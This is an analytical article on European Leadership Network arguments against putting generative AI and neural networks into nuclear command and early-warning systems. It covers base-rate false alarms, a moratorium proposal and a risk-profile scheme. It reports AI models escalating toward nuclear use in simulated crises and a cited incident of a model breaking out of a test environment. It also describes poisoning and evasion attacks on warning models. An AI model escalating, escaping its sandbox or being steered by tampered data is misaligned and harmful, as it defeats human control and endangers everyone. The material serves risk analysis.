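# The European Leadership Network on Generative AI in Nuclear Decision-Making

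## Nuclear command systems, generative AI and the European Leadership Network

The European Leadership Network (ELN) is a London think tank that works on European security and nuclear risk. Since 2023, a few of its writers have argued that the newest kinds of artificial intelligence are unfit for the systems that warn a state of nuclear attack and help its leaders choose a response. Alice Saltini first made the argument in a short commentary, then developed it in *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (2023), a report on China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises these five as nuclear-weapon states, and diplomats call them the P5. Saltini asked them for a moratorium, an agreed pause on putting certain AI models into nuclear systems. Later ELN texts have put more emphasis on risk thresholds and on safeguards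 that a state can adopt by itself.

### One warning, from satellite to president

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises the people, sensors, links and procedures by which a state detects an attack, decides what to do and passes orders to its nuclear forces. The Pentagon divides this work into five functions: situation monitoring, planning, decision-making, force direction and force management (Cortino and Murphy, 2026, *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*). Saltini's report identifies three areas where states have used AI or might use it: early warning, communication, and decision support, which means tools that summarise information or propose courses of action to decision-makers. The whole system must always get a president's order through and never let a weapon go off without one, a double requirement that American officials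 call "always/never".

The American system is the best documented. If a missile left a silo in Russia, satellites in high orbit would detect the heat of its engine within minutes of liftoff, and ground radars in places such as Alaska, Greenland and the United Kingdom would track it in the middle of its flight. Both streams of data go to processing centres. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes how software there compares the data with preset thresholds, such as a strong heat signature or a ballistic path. The software raises an alert automatically, but only if the readings pass the thresholds and at least two independent sensor systems agree. The requirement that two systems agree is officially called "dual phenomenology". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the two sources must work on different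 physical principles, such as infrared and radar. A fault in one should then not be mistaken for an attack.

The alert goes over secure channels to command centres such as the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, where senior officials check it against further sources. Meanwhile, decision-support software calculates each missile's trajectory, likely point of impact and arrival time. It also compares the track with intelligence databases to help analysts judge whether the alarm is genuine, and displays the results on maps and dashboards. The president confers with advisers but alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. If the president gives the order, an authenticated message goes to the silos, bombers and submarines. Submerged submarines are the hardest to reach, so the Navy uses very-low-frequency transmitters, whose signals penetrate seawater to a certain depth, and aircraft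 that can relay orders if the ground stations are out of action.

Detection, assessment, transmission and the decision itself must all happen while the missile is in flight. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2020) on the command of nuclear forces put the flight time at around 30 minutes from Russian territory, and perhaps half that from a submarine close to the American coast. Analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide, a figure the Congressional Research Service repeated in its 2024 edition. Decision time, the time between a warning and the last moment leaders can choose a response, is therefore very short even when every part of the system works.

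A state that plans to launch on warning retaliates when its sensors indicate an incoming attack, before the first warhead lands. It aims to launch before the attack can destroy its weapons and command posts, so it must decide based on sensor data that no explosion has yet confirmed.

British NC3 has to carry one authenticated firing message to a small force of submarines. *Technological Complexity and Risk Reduction* (Bianco and Paul, 2024) cites the view that this removes much of the complexity of larger arsenals. Saltini and her two co-authors describe China's system as simpler than the American or Russian one and free of Cold War hardware, allowing China to add new technology faster. India and Pakistan place their arsenals under councils led by their prime ministers. Most details of NC3 are secret in every country, so claims about what AI would do inside these systems rest on an approximate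 picture of what they contain now.

Much of the American network is decades old, and its renewal has raised the question of using AI. The Congressional Budget Office expects the Pentagon to spend $154 billion on sustaining and modernising NC3 between 2025 and 2034. General Anthony Cotton, as head of US Strategic Command, told Congress in 2025 that AI was "central" to the modernisation, but insisted that human judgement would remain the final authority on nuclear use. It is not publicly known whether any state has already put a large language model into NC3. Saltini and colleagues think it highly likely that cutting-edge AI is already being integrated. Part of their evidence is that OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to work with the US nuclear-weapons laboratories and the agency that oversees them on testing AI models. This is weak evidence, because testing models with a research laboratory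 is very different from using them in a warning centre.

### A fixed rule, an image detector and a language model

Saltini's 2023 report uses "AI" broadly, for any method by which machines mimic human thinking. By that definition, AI has been part of NC3 since the Cold War. The early kind is rule-based AI, in which engineers write down what the machine should do in each case. With an alert threshold, for example, the software raises the alarm if the heat reading exceeds a set value and the path is ballistic. Anyone with access to such a rule can read it and work out beforehand what it will do with a given input. But such rules cover only the cases their writers foresaw.

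The United States and the Soviet Union used automation of this sort to plan the logistics of launch orders, to target and guide missiles, and to get radar data to their officers faster. In early warning, it was meant to give officials more time to deliberate. Saltini recounts that both governments found the systems prone to false alarms and kept people in place to verify the data and make the decision.

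Machine learning replaced written rules with patterns that a program extracts from data. Its early methods handled only narrow problems. Deep learning, the form behind most recent advances, uses neural networks, which consist of large numbers of simple calculating units arranged in many layers. Developers feed the network examples, and a training procedure adjusts the strength of the connections between units until the outputs are correct.

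An image detector that searches satellite photographs for mobile missile launchers might learn to respond to edges in its first layers, shapes in its middle layers and whole structures in its deeper ones. Engineers don't choose these steps. State-of-the-art models can contain billions or even trillions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can fully reconstruct why a given picture led to a given answer. Specialists call this opacity, or the black-box problem. The detector can also report a launcher on an empty road. In *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* (2025), Saltini calls this kind of error a hallucination, a false output that a model gives with apparent confidence. Most people know the term from chatbots, but she also applies it to vision models.

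Generative AI is the part of deep learning that produces new content. It writes text or makes images, whereas the launcher detector can only attach labels from a list that its developers fixed in advance. The best-known type is the large language model (LLM). Its developers break a vast body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and train the model to predict the next one. By repeating this prediction, the model produces whole passages of fluent prose. Most LLMs use the transformer, a design from 2017 whose "attention" mechanism weighs how much each token in the input bears on the others.

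In a command post, an LLM might take in the warning report, the latest intelligence and the standing plans, and draft three options for the president with reasons for and against each. Testers can't score this advice as they would score a detector, by checking its output against photographs whose contents they know, because they have no set of correct responses to a nuclear attack. They also can't reliably judge the advice by how well it is written.

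ELN publications do not always focus on the same class of AI system. Saltini's first commentary addressed neural networks in general. It opens with an imagined war over Taiwan in 2029, in which a deep-learning detection system falsely reports submarine-launched missiles and the United States launches a counterattack. The scenario involves no language model. Her November report identified LLMs and other foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that developers adapt to particular tasks, as the gravest risk, but it also warned against opaque machine vision in satellite image analysis. The term "generative AI" therefore covers her main concern but not every system she wants states to restrain. Findings about chatbots and infrared detectors bear only indirectly on each other.

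### The organisation and its texts

The ELN describes itself as an independent, non-partisan, pan-European network of past, present and future leaders. It counted over 300 members in November 2023 and over 450 by February 2026. Its work on nuclear decisions and new technology began in 2020, before LLMs were widely known, and its *Nuclear and New Technologies* project still treats AI as one of six technologies, alongside autonomous weapons and drones, counterspace capabilities, offensive cyber capabilities, deepfakes and quantum technologies. The project's premise is that these technologies will affect a crisis in combination, and that studying them separately misses part of the danger.

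Governments have funded much of the relevant work. The US State Department's arms control bureau helped to fund Saltini's November 2023 report, which asked the United States, among others, to hold back. The German Federal Foreign Office supported the project's 2024 framework and 2026 workshop report, and the EU funded Saltini's 2025 brief through a consortium of non-proliferation think tanks. The ELN's publications carry a disclaimer that it "holds no formal policy positions" as an institution and that the opinions are the authors' own. Its texts on AI and nuclear weapons therefore do not set out an ELN doctrine, though their authors' views overlap.

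Six of them matter most.

- 2023, ahead of that year's NPT preparatory meeting: Saltini's commentary called for a moratorium on neural networks in critical NC3 systems, ideally by all nine nuclear-armed states and at least by the P5.
- 13 November 2023: Saltini's report compared the attitudes of the P5, drawing on two expert workshops and on four commissioned bibliographies of Chinese, French, Russian and British thinking. It also proposed a way to profile the risk of a given model in a given role.
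- 19 July 2024: Bianco and Paul published the Guardrails and Self-Assessment Framework, which sets out the risks that the six technologies pose in combination and offers measures against which states can check their own systems.
- 11 February 2025: Saltini's policy brief named unreliability, opacity, susceptibility to cyber threats and misalignment (a model's pursuit of ends its users did not want) as the main faults of advanced AI. It asked for thresholds for integration and urged the European Union to lead international talks.
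- 27 February 2026: Pogrebna and Paul (2026), in *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making*, reported on a workshop in which participants worked through a simulated nuclear crisis three times, first without disruptive technologies, then with them, and finally with added warnings about bias.
- 27 July 2026: Nikita Gryazin's commentary, the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026), answered a declaration by an assembly that included Nobel laureates and religious leaders, which had called for a treaty against the reckless integration of AI into nuclear command. Gryazin thought a treaty worth considering but slow, and gave priority to hotlines, notifications and other measures that buy leaders time.

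Saltini had left the ELN by the time the 2025 brief appeared. Its title page lists her as a former policy fellow and as a non-resident expert at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, an American institute. She wrote the brief for a seminar of the EU consortium, and the ELN republished it. The Institute for Security and Technology in the United States published the July 2025 primer on NC3, which she wrote with Mishra and Reiner. The ELN still lists her as a member of its network for younger specialists, though she now works at the Rhode Island School of Design.

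## How generative AI could mislead a nuclear decision

### The false alarm of 2029

Saltini's first commentary opens with a scenario set a few months into a war over Taiwan. China and the United States have both suffered immense losses and reached an impasse. For four years, American officers have relied on a detection system that runs on a deep-learning model. Its developers trained the model on synthetic data (artificial examples rather than recordings of real events), and so far it has caught every test launch. Then it reports a barrage of JL-3s, China's submarine-launched ballistic missiles. A human operator assesses the report but has no time to verify it by other means, and the United States launches a counterattack. The barrage never happened, and nobody can establish why the model reported one, though some people blame a submarine's routine surfacing drill in peculiar atmospheric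 conditions.

The error originates in the model's training, years before the alarm. Nobody has recordings of a wartime salvo of JL-3s, so the developers had to simulate one, and their simulations evidently included nothing like a surfacing drill under unusual sky conditions. When the model receives this unfamiliar input, it returns a hallucination. The operator needs to know which features of the data produced it but can't find out because the model is opaque. That leaves the operator to rely on the system's record, and four years without a missed launch are a strong reason to believe it. A person makes the decision in this scenario, as the human-in-the-loop rule requires, but the rule doesn't help because that person has almost nothing to go on except the machine's output.

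Saltini elsewhere discusses enemies tampering with a model and a model pursuing aims its users did not want, but neither fault is involved here.

The scene also leaves out dual phenomenology, the American requirement that two independent sensor systems agree, and Saltini does not explain what has happened to it by 2029. Her scenario is plausible only if this check has somehow failed. A single model might now combine the infrared and radar data into one assessment, in which case one mistake could defeat both checks, or the officers might have acted on one source because the missiles seemed so close. A reader who assumes that the old cross-check survives should think the scenario much less likely.

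### How much an alarm proves

The system's perfect record covers only real test launches, so it shows that the system missed none of them but not how often it raises false alarms. A system that sounded the alarm constantly would have scored just as well. To measure false alarms, evaluators have to check whether the system stays silent on days without launches. A more sensitive detector usually misses fewer launches but raises more false alarms. The mathematical model in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018) treats this balance between false and missed alerts as central to an intelligence analyst's decision to warn a superior.

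Even a low false-alarm rate can mislead if attacks are rare enough. Take an illustrative detector that gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years, and catches 99% of real attacks. If p is the chance of an attack on a given day, Bayes' theorem gives the chance that an alarm is real:

0.99p / (0.99p + 0.0001 × (1 − p))

If p, the daily chance of a nuclear attack, is one in 1,000,000, the detector would report about one real attack and raise about 100 false alarms over a million days, so an alarm would be only about 1% likely to be real. If p is one in 1,000, there would be about 1,000 attacks over the same period. The same detector would catch about 990 of them and still raise about 100 false alarms, so an alarm would be about 91% likely to be real. These numbers do not describe any actual system, and nobody knows the daily chance of a nuclear attack.

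The same arithmetic applies in other fields. *Provocative radio transients and base rate bias* (2012) gives the example of a search for alien radio signals in which ten signals in a million are artificial and the software classifies each kind correctly 99.9% of the time. The software would flag about 1,000 natural signals along with the ten artificial ones. In computer security, Stefan Axelsson argued in 2000 that a useful intrusion detector needs a low false-alarm rate as well as a high detection rate. According to *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), the field still lacks a clear understanding of how low the false-alarm rate has to be.

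The officers of 2029 are at war with a nuclear power, so they are right to take an alarm more seriously than they would in peacetime. But even in the 91% case, about one alarm in eleven is false, and a counterattack on a false alarm would start a nuclear war. The false-alarm rate may also rise in wartime, when submarines move differently and both sides jam sensors. If it rises tenfold while the daily chance of attack stays at one in 1,000, only about half of alarms are real. Four years without a false alarm would not rule out the higher rate. Our illustrative detector has an 86% chance of going that long without one, and a detector with ten times the false-alarm rate still has a 23% chance.

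A second detector helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first's. Two detectors with the same figures would both raise a false alarm on the same day only once in 100 million days. Even if the daily chance of attack were one in a million, an alarm from both would be about 99% likely to be real. But if the developers trained both on the same simulations, a drill that causes a false alarm in one may also cause one in the other, and most of the gain disappears. Participants in the workshops behind Saltini's 2023 report recognised this danger and wanted separate warning systems that do not all depend on the same AI data sources.

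### How each fault could lead to an error

**Hallucination** can cause false alarms or missed attacks. Saltini imagines a system that mistakes an unfamiliar atmospheric phenomenon for incoming missiles, which could lead to an unprovoked nuclear strike, and another that mistakes incoming missiles for a meteor, which could leave leaders unaware of a real attack. A model used for decision support might misjudge a threat or a target.

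In her 2025 brief, Saltini explains that a model can hallucinate even when every component works as its engineers intended. Today's advanced models are statistical, she points out, and real events don't follow the smooth probability distributions that these models have learned.

Nuclear warning systems gave false alarms before deep learning existed. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) recounts the best-known case, from 1983, when the Soviet satellite warning system Oko falsely reported five American missiles. To argue against neural networks in particular, Saltini has to show both that they make mistakes and that people will find these mistakes harder to predict or recognise than those of older machines. She bases the second claim on the networks' opacity.

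**Opacity** makes a false alarm harder to catch, though it does not cause one. When an alarm depends on a fixed threshold, an officer who doubts it can look up which reading crossed the threshold and consider whether the weather might explain it, but a neural network has no such rule to check. Saltini's first commentary concludes that a state could not verify the model's predictions or hold anyone accountable for them. Participants in the ELN's tabletop exercises found that they could often judge whether an AI system had been reliable only after the crisis was over.

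Saltini acknowledges that researchers are working on this. She calls mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a trained network and work out what its parts do, promising. But she holds that no technique yet makes large models interpretable without some loss of performance. That trade-off applies to models designed to be simple enough to read. It applies less well to reverse-engineering, since a researcher can study a network without making it perform worse, but can so far explain only parts of what it does. The difference hardly matters to an officer with a few minutes to decide, because neither approach yet offers a complete explanation of a powerful model's output.

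**Tampering** lets an adversary cause the same errors deliberately. Saltini's first commentary describes two broad kinds of attack. In data poisoning, someone alters the training examples so that the model learns a false pattern. In evasion, someone gives a finished model an input that it will misread. Either might produce a false warning, which could suit an outsider who wants two nuclear powers to fight, or conceal a real launch, which would suit an attacker who wants surprise. Officers who suspect tampering may also disregard a true warning.

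Saltini says that a single altered data point can compromise a system. This is a stronger claim than her argument needs, and she doesn't estimate how hard it would be to reach the training data of a closed military program. She can reasonably claim that deep learning systems can be attacked in ways that fixed rules can't, and that defences are still inadequate. In the European Leadership Network's *A Guardrails and Self-Assessment Framework for EDTs in NC3* (2024), Bianco and Paul suggest that malware could manipulate AI (one of the emerging and disruptive technologies, or EDTs, of the title) to remove valid warnings or create false ones.

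**Misalignment** occurs when a system that recommends actions follows its instructions but misses their purpose. Suppose commanders ask a model for the plan that would end a war soonest with the fewest losses on their own side. A large first strike on the enemy's missiles might meet both criteria, although no leader meant to consider one. Saltini cites a simulation by Rivera and colleagues in which five AI models tended to escalate. One model's explanation for moving towards nuclear war was "I just want to have peace in the world".

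She cautions in a note that the researchers tested the models without modifying them, and that further training could probably remove the behaviour as a default. She still worries about unusual situations outside the training data, where a model's behaviour is hard to predict. A nuclear crisis is certainly such a situation. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, reports that newer models have also tended to use nuclear weapons in simulated crises at King's College London.

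Gryazin's July 2026 commentary for the European Leadership Network cites a real incident, not a war game, in which OpenAI's AI broke out of a test environment and gained access to outside infrastructure. He concludes that assurances about a model's behaviour are not enough, and that separate barriers must keep AI tools away from data and functions they are not authorised to use. He cautions that the breach does not show that an LLM could penetrate a nuclear command system.

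**The lack of real attack data** makes the other faults worse. There has never been a nuclear exchange between two nuclear powers. Saltini infers that developers would have to build their training sets largely from synthetic data, and that flaws in those sets would increase both hallucination and the danger from tampering. The simulation's designers decide what an attack looks like, how many missiles it involves and what else is in the sky, and the model learns their assumptions. If evaluators then test it on examples from the same simulation, it may score very well and still fail on an event the designers did not imagine.

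The data shortage is far worse for a model that advises on retaliation than for one that detects missiles. States launch missiles in tests, so a detector's developers have some real heat signatures and flight paths, though none from a wartime salvo. Developers of a model that advises on retaliation have memoirs, doctrine and war games, but no set of nuclear decisions with known outcomes from which the model could learn which advice was good.

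### Detectors and advisers

The system in the Taiwan story is a detector, so a ban on generative AI alone would not cover it. The story therefore supports a moratorium on all neural networks better than one aimed mainly at LLMs. The faults take different forms in detectors and language models.

| Fault | In an image or missile detector | In a language model that advises |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | A false detection or a missed launch | Invented facts or enemy intentions in fluent prose |
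| Opacity | Nobody can fully trace why it gave a label | It can also write a plausible explanation that does not match how it reached its answer |
| Tampering | Altered training images or deceptive sensor inputs | Also deceptive text in the documents it reads |
| Misalignment | Little scope, since it only attaches labels | Advice that serves an unwanted end or relies on unwanted means |
| Lack of attack data | Some real test launches, no wartime salvo | No nuclear decisions with known outcomes |

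Four of the five hold for deep learning generally. Misalignment requires a system that chooses or ranks actions, but that system need not be generative. A planning program that learned by trial and error could also pursue the wrong goal. Fewer claims are specific to generative AI. It can make up evidence, and it can argue for a conclusion in language that a tired official finds persuasive. People can also use the same model for almost any task, so they may use it where no one has tested it.

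Bianco and Paul also think it is crucial to distinguish AI used for detection and targeting from AI used as a "trusted advisor". They worry that a leader under attack may have to endorse the machine's course of action or depend on other machines to suggest an alternative. The base-rate calculation has no equivalent for an AI advisor, because testers have no correct answers against which to count its errors.

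Language models may affect nuclear decisions mostly through systems outside NC3. In her 2025 brief, Saltini warns that errors in intelligence platforms or conventional military systems could spill over into nuclear decisions. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, considers today's LLMs "too brittle, skewed, and opaque" for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions. He still expects their use to spread through government.

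An intelligence analyst might use an LLM to summarise reports on Chinese submarine movements, and the summary might wrongly describe a drill as a deployment. If a colleague copies that sentence into a broader assessment, and a second AI system uses the assessment to estimate the risk of attack, the estimate could reach a nuclear planner who does not know that an LLM wrote the original sentence. Rules about AI in launch systems would not prevent this error. Shanahan calls such chains cascading effects and wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

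He also sees no evidence that any nuclear state intends to put AI directly into its NC3 systems, whereas Saltini and her co-authors think it highly likely that states are already integrating cutting-edge AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* says simpler forms of AI are already used in areas such as early-warning sensors. The disagreement is partly about what counts as AI. The indirect route is a safer basis for the case against LLMs because it does not depend on guesses about secret systems.

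### Fear of a rival's AI

The ELN authors argue that states might adopt these systems despite their serious faults partly because of the security dilemma, in which one state's effort to make itself safer leaves its rivals feeling less safe, and their reactions leave everyone worse off. Saltini writes that a rival might react to a state's new AI by matching it, looking for a different kind of counter, or changing its nuclear doctrine.

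Each reaction could make the technical faults more dangerous. A state that hurries to match its rival may install a model before testing it properly. A state that wants to counter its rival's AI may invest in ways to deceive it, which increases the threat of tampering. The most serious effect may be on doctrine. If a government believes that AI can help an enemy find its submarines and mobile launchers, it may doubt that enough of them would survive a first strike. It then has a reason to adopt launch on warning, which would make it depend more on the sensors whose reliability is in question. Shanahan considers tracking such forces especially destabilising. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) discusses second-strike credibility and AI-enabled non-nuclear weapons as risks in their own right, alongside AI in NC3.

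Saltini's 2023 report offers some evidence that governments think this way. She found that all five NPT nuclear-weapon states fear that an adversary will integrate advanced AI first. Chinese analysts worry that AI-enabled command systems could threaten other states' ability to retaliate and make a pre-emptive strike more tempting. Russian analysts see investment in military AI as necessary despite the known risks. French thinkers worry less about the technology itself than about other nuclear states relying on it too much.

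This evidence establishes a motive, but it does not show that any state has put an unready model into NC3 out of fear. According to the report, some experts see nuclear adoption moving more slowly than adoption elsewhere in the armed forces because the algorithms are unpredictable. Still, the summary of *Firebreaks*, a project on practical safeguards by the European Leadership Network and two American partners, refers to military leaders who want faster adoption of AI in nuclear systems or those adjacent to them. The dilemma can also arise without any deployment. Shanahan observes that the mere perception that a state is integrating AI into its nuclear command could be destabilising, which makes secrecy part of the problem.

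Concern about the danger extends beyond a few ELN writers. In February 2026 the ELN and four other organisations joined in a statement, the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network's *Support for Preventing the Accidental, Mistaken, or Unauthorized Use* (2026), that linked the use of AI in attack warning, threat assessment and decision-making to a growing danger of nuclear use. The ELN signed it in its own name, despite its usual disclaimer.

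### What the critics concede

None of the ELN authors wants nuclear forces to do without AI entirely. Saltini grants that AI could help people vet possible missile launches faster as the volume of sensor data grows, and that it might distinguish between types of attack. It could spot launch preparations in satellite images, monitor the health of equipment and strengthen cyber defences. It does not get tired, and it may reduce some human errors and biases. Faster analysis could also clear up an ambiguous event before leaders feel compelled to act on it, but only if the system is reliable and transparent, and she thinks current models are neither.

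Several of these benefits come from the same functions as the dangers. A model that finds launch preparations in a photograph can also report preparations that aren't there. Saltini's 2025 brief addresses this by looking at how a state uses the model. She considers AI most beneficial in narrow functions designed with redundancy and human oversight, so that another system can carry on if the AI fails. An opaque vision model that feeds a warning centre with no independent check would be very risky. The same model might be useful as an additional source if its developers had largely dealt with hallucination and cyber threats.

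If officers may raise an alert when either the AI or the older sensors detect an attack, the AI adds its own false alarms to those from the sensors. If both must detect an attack, the AI cannot cause a false alert by itself, but it can block a true one by missing the attack.

Training is the least controversial use. Saltini even finds a benefit in hallucination, because a model that invents strange situations could let officers practice for crises that no planner would have written. Some of the scenarios would be unrealistic, but that would do little harm in an exercise.

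Bianco and Paul accept that new technologies can improve sensors, data analysis and real-time awareness of events. They think AI could help leaders validate data and cope with information overload, but they also expect these technologies to give leaders far more information to consider. The ELN's 2023 exercises gave some support to this expectation. Many participants put the AI aside during the simulated crisis and went back to traditional systems for both data analysis and early warning.

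## The moratorium and the risk profile behind it

Saltini called for a moratorium twice in 2023, and the two calls differ on who would stop, what they would stop and for how long. By November she had narrowed the proposal to the largest models in the most dangerous roles.

| | Commentary before the 2023 NPT meeting | Report of November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Ideally all nine nuclear-armed states, at least the P5 | The P5 |
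| What they pause | Putting neural networks into critical NC3 systems | Putting LLMs and other foundation models into the NC3 areas where integration risk is highest |
| When the pause ends | When states have robust criteria for deployment, or when interpretability and reliability improve substantially | When the models are entirely interpretable and developers have solved their technological risks |

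In the commentary, Saltini wants all nine nuclear-armed states to join the pause but expects difficulty, because some of them already avoid talks on nuclear arms control. She therefore asks at least the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the NPT to begin discussing one, since the treaty gives them a place to do it. A pause limited to those five would leave India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan free to install whatever they liked, including in their warning systems. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, describes how two of those four states, India and Pakistan, fought for several days in May 2025, with Indian airstrikes reaching deep into Pakistan.

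Saltini hoped to lay the groundwork through the NPT's own meetings. The draft final document of the treaty's 2022 review conference included a paragraph, to which no party objected, committing the nuclear-weapon states to more regular dialogue on emerging technologies. She wanted the preparatory sessions to build on that paragraph before the next review conference in 2026. The 2026 conference ended without agreement on an outcome document, as Perry World House notes. Her November report also suggested using a United Nations summit and a conference in Seoul on military AI, both planned for 2024.

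### When the pause would end

The table gives the commentary's closing words on when the moratorium should end, but Saltini states the condition differently earlier in the text. Near the beginning, the moratorium lasts until the technology is "fully explainable" and its limitations are solved. In the middle, it lasts until states have explored and mitigated the risks and adopted formal regulations. On the ELN's web page for Saltini's November report, it lasts until a comprehensive risk framework has been developed and agreed.

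These conditions could produce very different moratoriums. Negotiators might write deployment criteria within a few years while the models remained just as opaque. The pause would then end under the condition in the commentary's closing words or the one on the web page, but not under the report's. The report's condition may also be impossible to meet. If hallucination is inherent in statistical models, as Saltini's 2025 brief suggests, developers may reduce it without ever solving it, and the pause would become a permanent ban on this kind of model.

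Saltini's stated purpose for the moratorium fits the looser conditions better. She describes it as a buffer in which states could assess the technology and discuss ethical standards, rules of engagement and methods of verification. She had earlier offered the American halt to nuclear testing in 1992 as a precedent. A buffer needs an end that the parties can reach, and it is not obvious that they could reach one that requires the technology to be "entirely interpretable".

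She proposes lighter measures for models outside the pause. The P5 would jointly commit to keeping a human in the loop for any launch decision. American officials would discuss human control and over-reliance on automation with their Chinese and Russian counterparts, while experts acting unofficially worked on testing procedures. She also suggests that states map their fears of one another's nuclear AI, and that the P5 consider a shared laboratory for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail. Such a laboratory is hard to imagine for systems in use, because if it exposed a flaw in a Chinese warning model, the American testers would know how to exploit it. It might work for general models that no state has yet adopted.

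### The measures in the profile

The November moratorium depends on a risk profile, a set of measures for describing a particular model in a particular role. Saltini introduced the profile because risk depends on both the model and its role. A model's opacity matters less when it is used to find an efficient communication path than when it is used to advise on strategy, and a task that is safe for a simple program may be unsafe for a neural network.

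She calls the first group of measures technological risks:

- Transparency is the degree to which people can understand how the model reached its output.
- Generalisability is the model's ability to handle different tasks, domains and methods.
- Performance is its competence at those tasks, as measured by benchmarks.
- Scalability is its capacity to maintain or improve its performance with more data or computing power.
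- Reliability covers its tendency to hallucinate, its exposure to cyber attack, and its alignment with human values and control.

Generalisability, performance and scalability would normally count as strengths. Saltini includes them because she thinks that as models grow and perform better, they introduce new risks and their reliability risks increase. She doesn't explain the mechanism in detail, but a plausible one is that officials give a capable, general model more work, including work nobody has tested it for. The link between better performance and greater risk is doubtful as a general rule, however. A detector that raises fewer false alarms than its predecessor performs better and is, to that extent, safer. An assessor who counted its performance as a risk and its reliability as a strength would need some way to combine the two.

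The second group, integration risks, concerns the model's place in NC3. Saltini sorts possible roles into four levels of impact:

- Low: monitoring the health of systems, choosing communication paths and training.
- Moderate: analysing sensor data, strengthening cyber defences and logistics.
- High: suggesting courses of action in a crisis, identifying launch preparations and identifying targets.
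- Very high: autonomous retaliation.

She then distinguishes three levels of autonomy. Light automation takes over a single task. A semi-autonomous system does more, but crucial decisions require human intervention. A fully autonomous system decides and operates without human intervention. She intends the measures to be "model agnostic", so that states can still use them if a new design replaces today's neural networks.

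### An adviser, an image reader and a router

Saltini comments on particular uses but does not complete the risk profile for any system. The next table applies her definitions to three cases. The impact entries follow her examples, and the others are estimates for a typical system of each kind.

| Measure | LLM that proposes responses in a crisis | Image model that looks for launch preparations | Neural network that chooses communication routes |
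|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Very low | Low | Low |
| Generalisability | Broad | Narrow | Narrow |
| Performance | Strong on general tests, unknown for nuclear advice | Testable on photographs with known contents | Testable by whether messages arrive, and how fast |
| Scalability | High | Depends on the design | Probably limited |
| Reliability | Invented facts, planted text, misaligned advice | False or missed detections, deceptive images | Bad routes, interference by an attacker |
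| Impact | High | High | Low |
| Autonomy | Semi-autonomous | Semi-autonomous | Full |
| Inside the November pause? | Yes, on the likely reading | Unclear | No |

The LLM is the case Saltini had most in mind. It is opaque, people can use it for almost anything, and she names its role among her examples of high impact. The president still decides, so the system is only semi-autonomous. Whether the moratorium covers it depends on what she means by the areas with the "highest integration risks". She almost certainly means to include the high level as well as the top one, because she singles out the use of these models in "high-impact decision-making situations" as a particular concern. If she meant only the top level, the moratorium would prevent only autonomous retaliation.

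Whether the moratorium covers the image model is less clear. The model's role is also high impact, and Saltini's warning about opaque machine vision applies to it directly. In her executive summary, she calls for a moratorium on "high-risk AI models", which would include it. But in her recommendation she singles out LLMs and other foundation models, and a detector built for one task is neither. Two diplomats could therefore read the report and disagree about whether their governments had to switch the detector off. If a developer built the same tool by adapting a large general-purpose model, both wordings would cover it, though its task and its effect on a crisis would be the same.

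Saltini's low rating for the routing tool seems reasonable in ordinary conditions. Officers need the message to arrive and have little need for an explanation of its route. If the tool makes a poor choice, another link can carry the traffic. But a warning or a launch order may have only minutes to get through, and an attacker who could influence the tool might steer messages onto a link they planned to jam. The low rating therefore depends on working backups, which the profile does not measure.

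### Weights, and a top level that few states want

The profile gives no weights, no formula for combining the measures and no score above which a state should keep a system out. Suppose assessors scored technological risk from 1 to 3, impact from 1 to 4 and autonomy from 1 to 3. They might give the LLM 3, 3 and 2, the image model 2, 3 and 2, and the routing tool 2, 1 and 3. The three systems would get 8, 7 and 6 out of 10 if the scores were added, and 18, 12 and 6 out of 36 if they were multiplied. A rule to pause any system that reached half the maximum would stop all three under addition but only the LLM under multiplication. A state that wanted to keep its image model could accept every score and argue for multiplication to avoid the pause.

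Saltini presents the profile as an initial concept and leaves the scoring system to later work. The omission matters because she intended the scores to decide what the moratorium covered. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed that American defence and nuclear agencies, including Strategic Command, develop a risk assessment framework for AI in NC3. A single government could then set the weights without negotiating with other states, but its rivals would have no reason to accept the result.

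At the highest level of impact, the moratorium would restrain states very little. Saltini infers from public records that all five P5 states consider the complete automation of nuclear decisions unacceptable. More recent statements support this. The American Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* quotes Russia's statement, in its national report to the 2026 NPT conference, that human judgement plays "a decisive role" in the field of nuclear weapons. It also notes that Presidents Biden and Xi jointly affirmed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

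The agreement may have an exception. Saltini recounts that during the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union generally considered automated command viable only if the people in charge were physically unable to act. A government could reject automation in public and still keep it in reserve for the aftermath of a successful first strike. She also finds that the nature and extent of human control in Russian systems are still debated. A ban on autonomous retaliation would have some value if it closed this exception, but the report's wording does not mention the exception.

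The impact scale also has a wide gap below its top level. Russian experts have discussed using AI for the semi-automatic transmission of launch orders, according to the survey of national views in Saltini's report. Such a system would do more than suggest a course of action but less than retaliate on its own, and none of her examples shows where it belongs. "Autonomous retaliation" also builds autonomy into the impact scale, although autonomy has its own scale, so any formula that used both would count autonomy twice.

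### The detector that might escape

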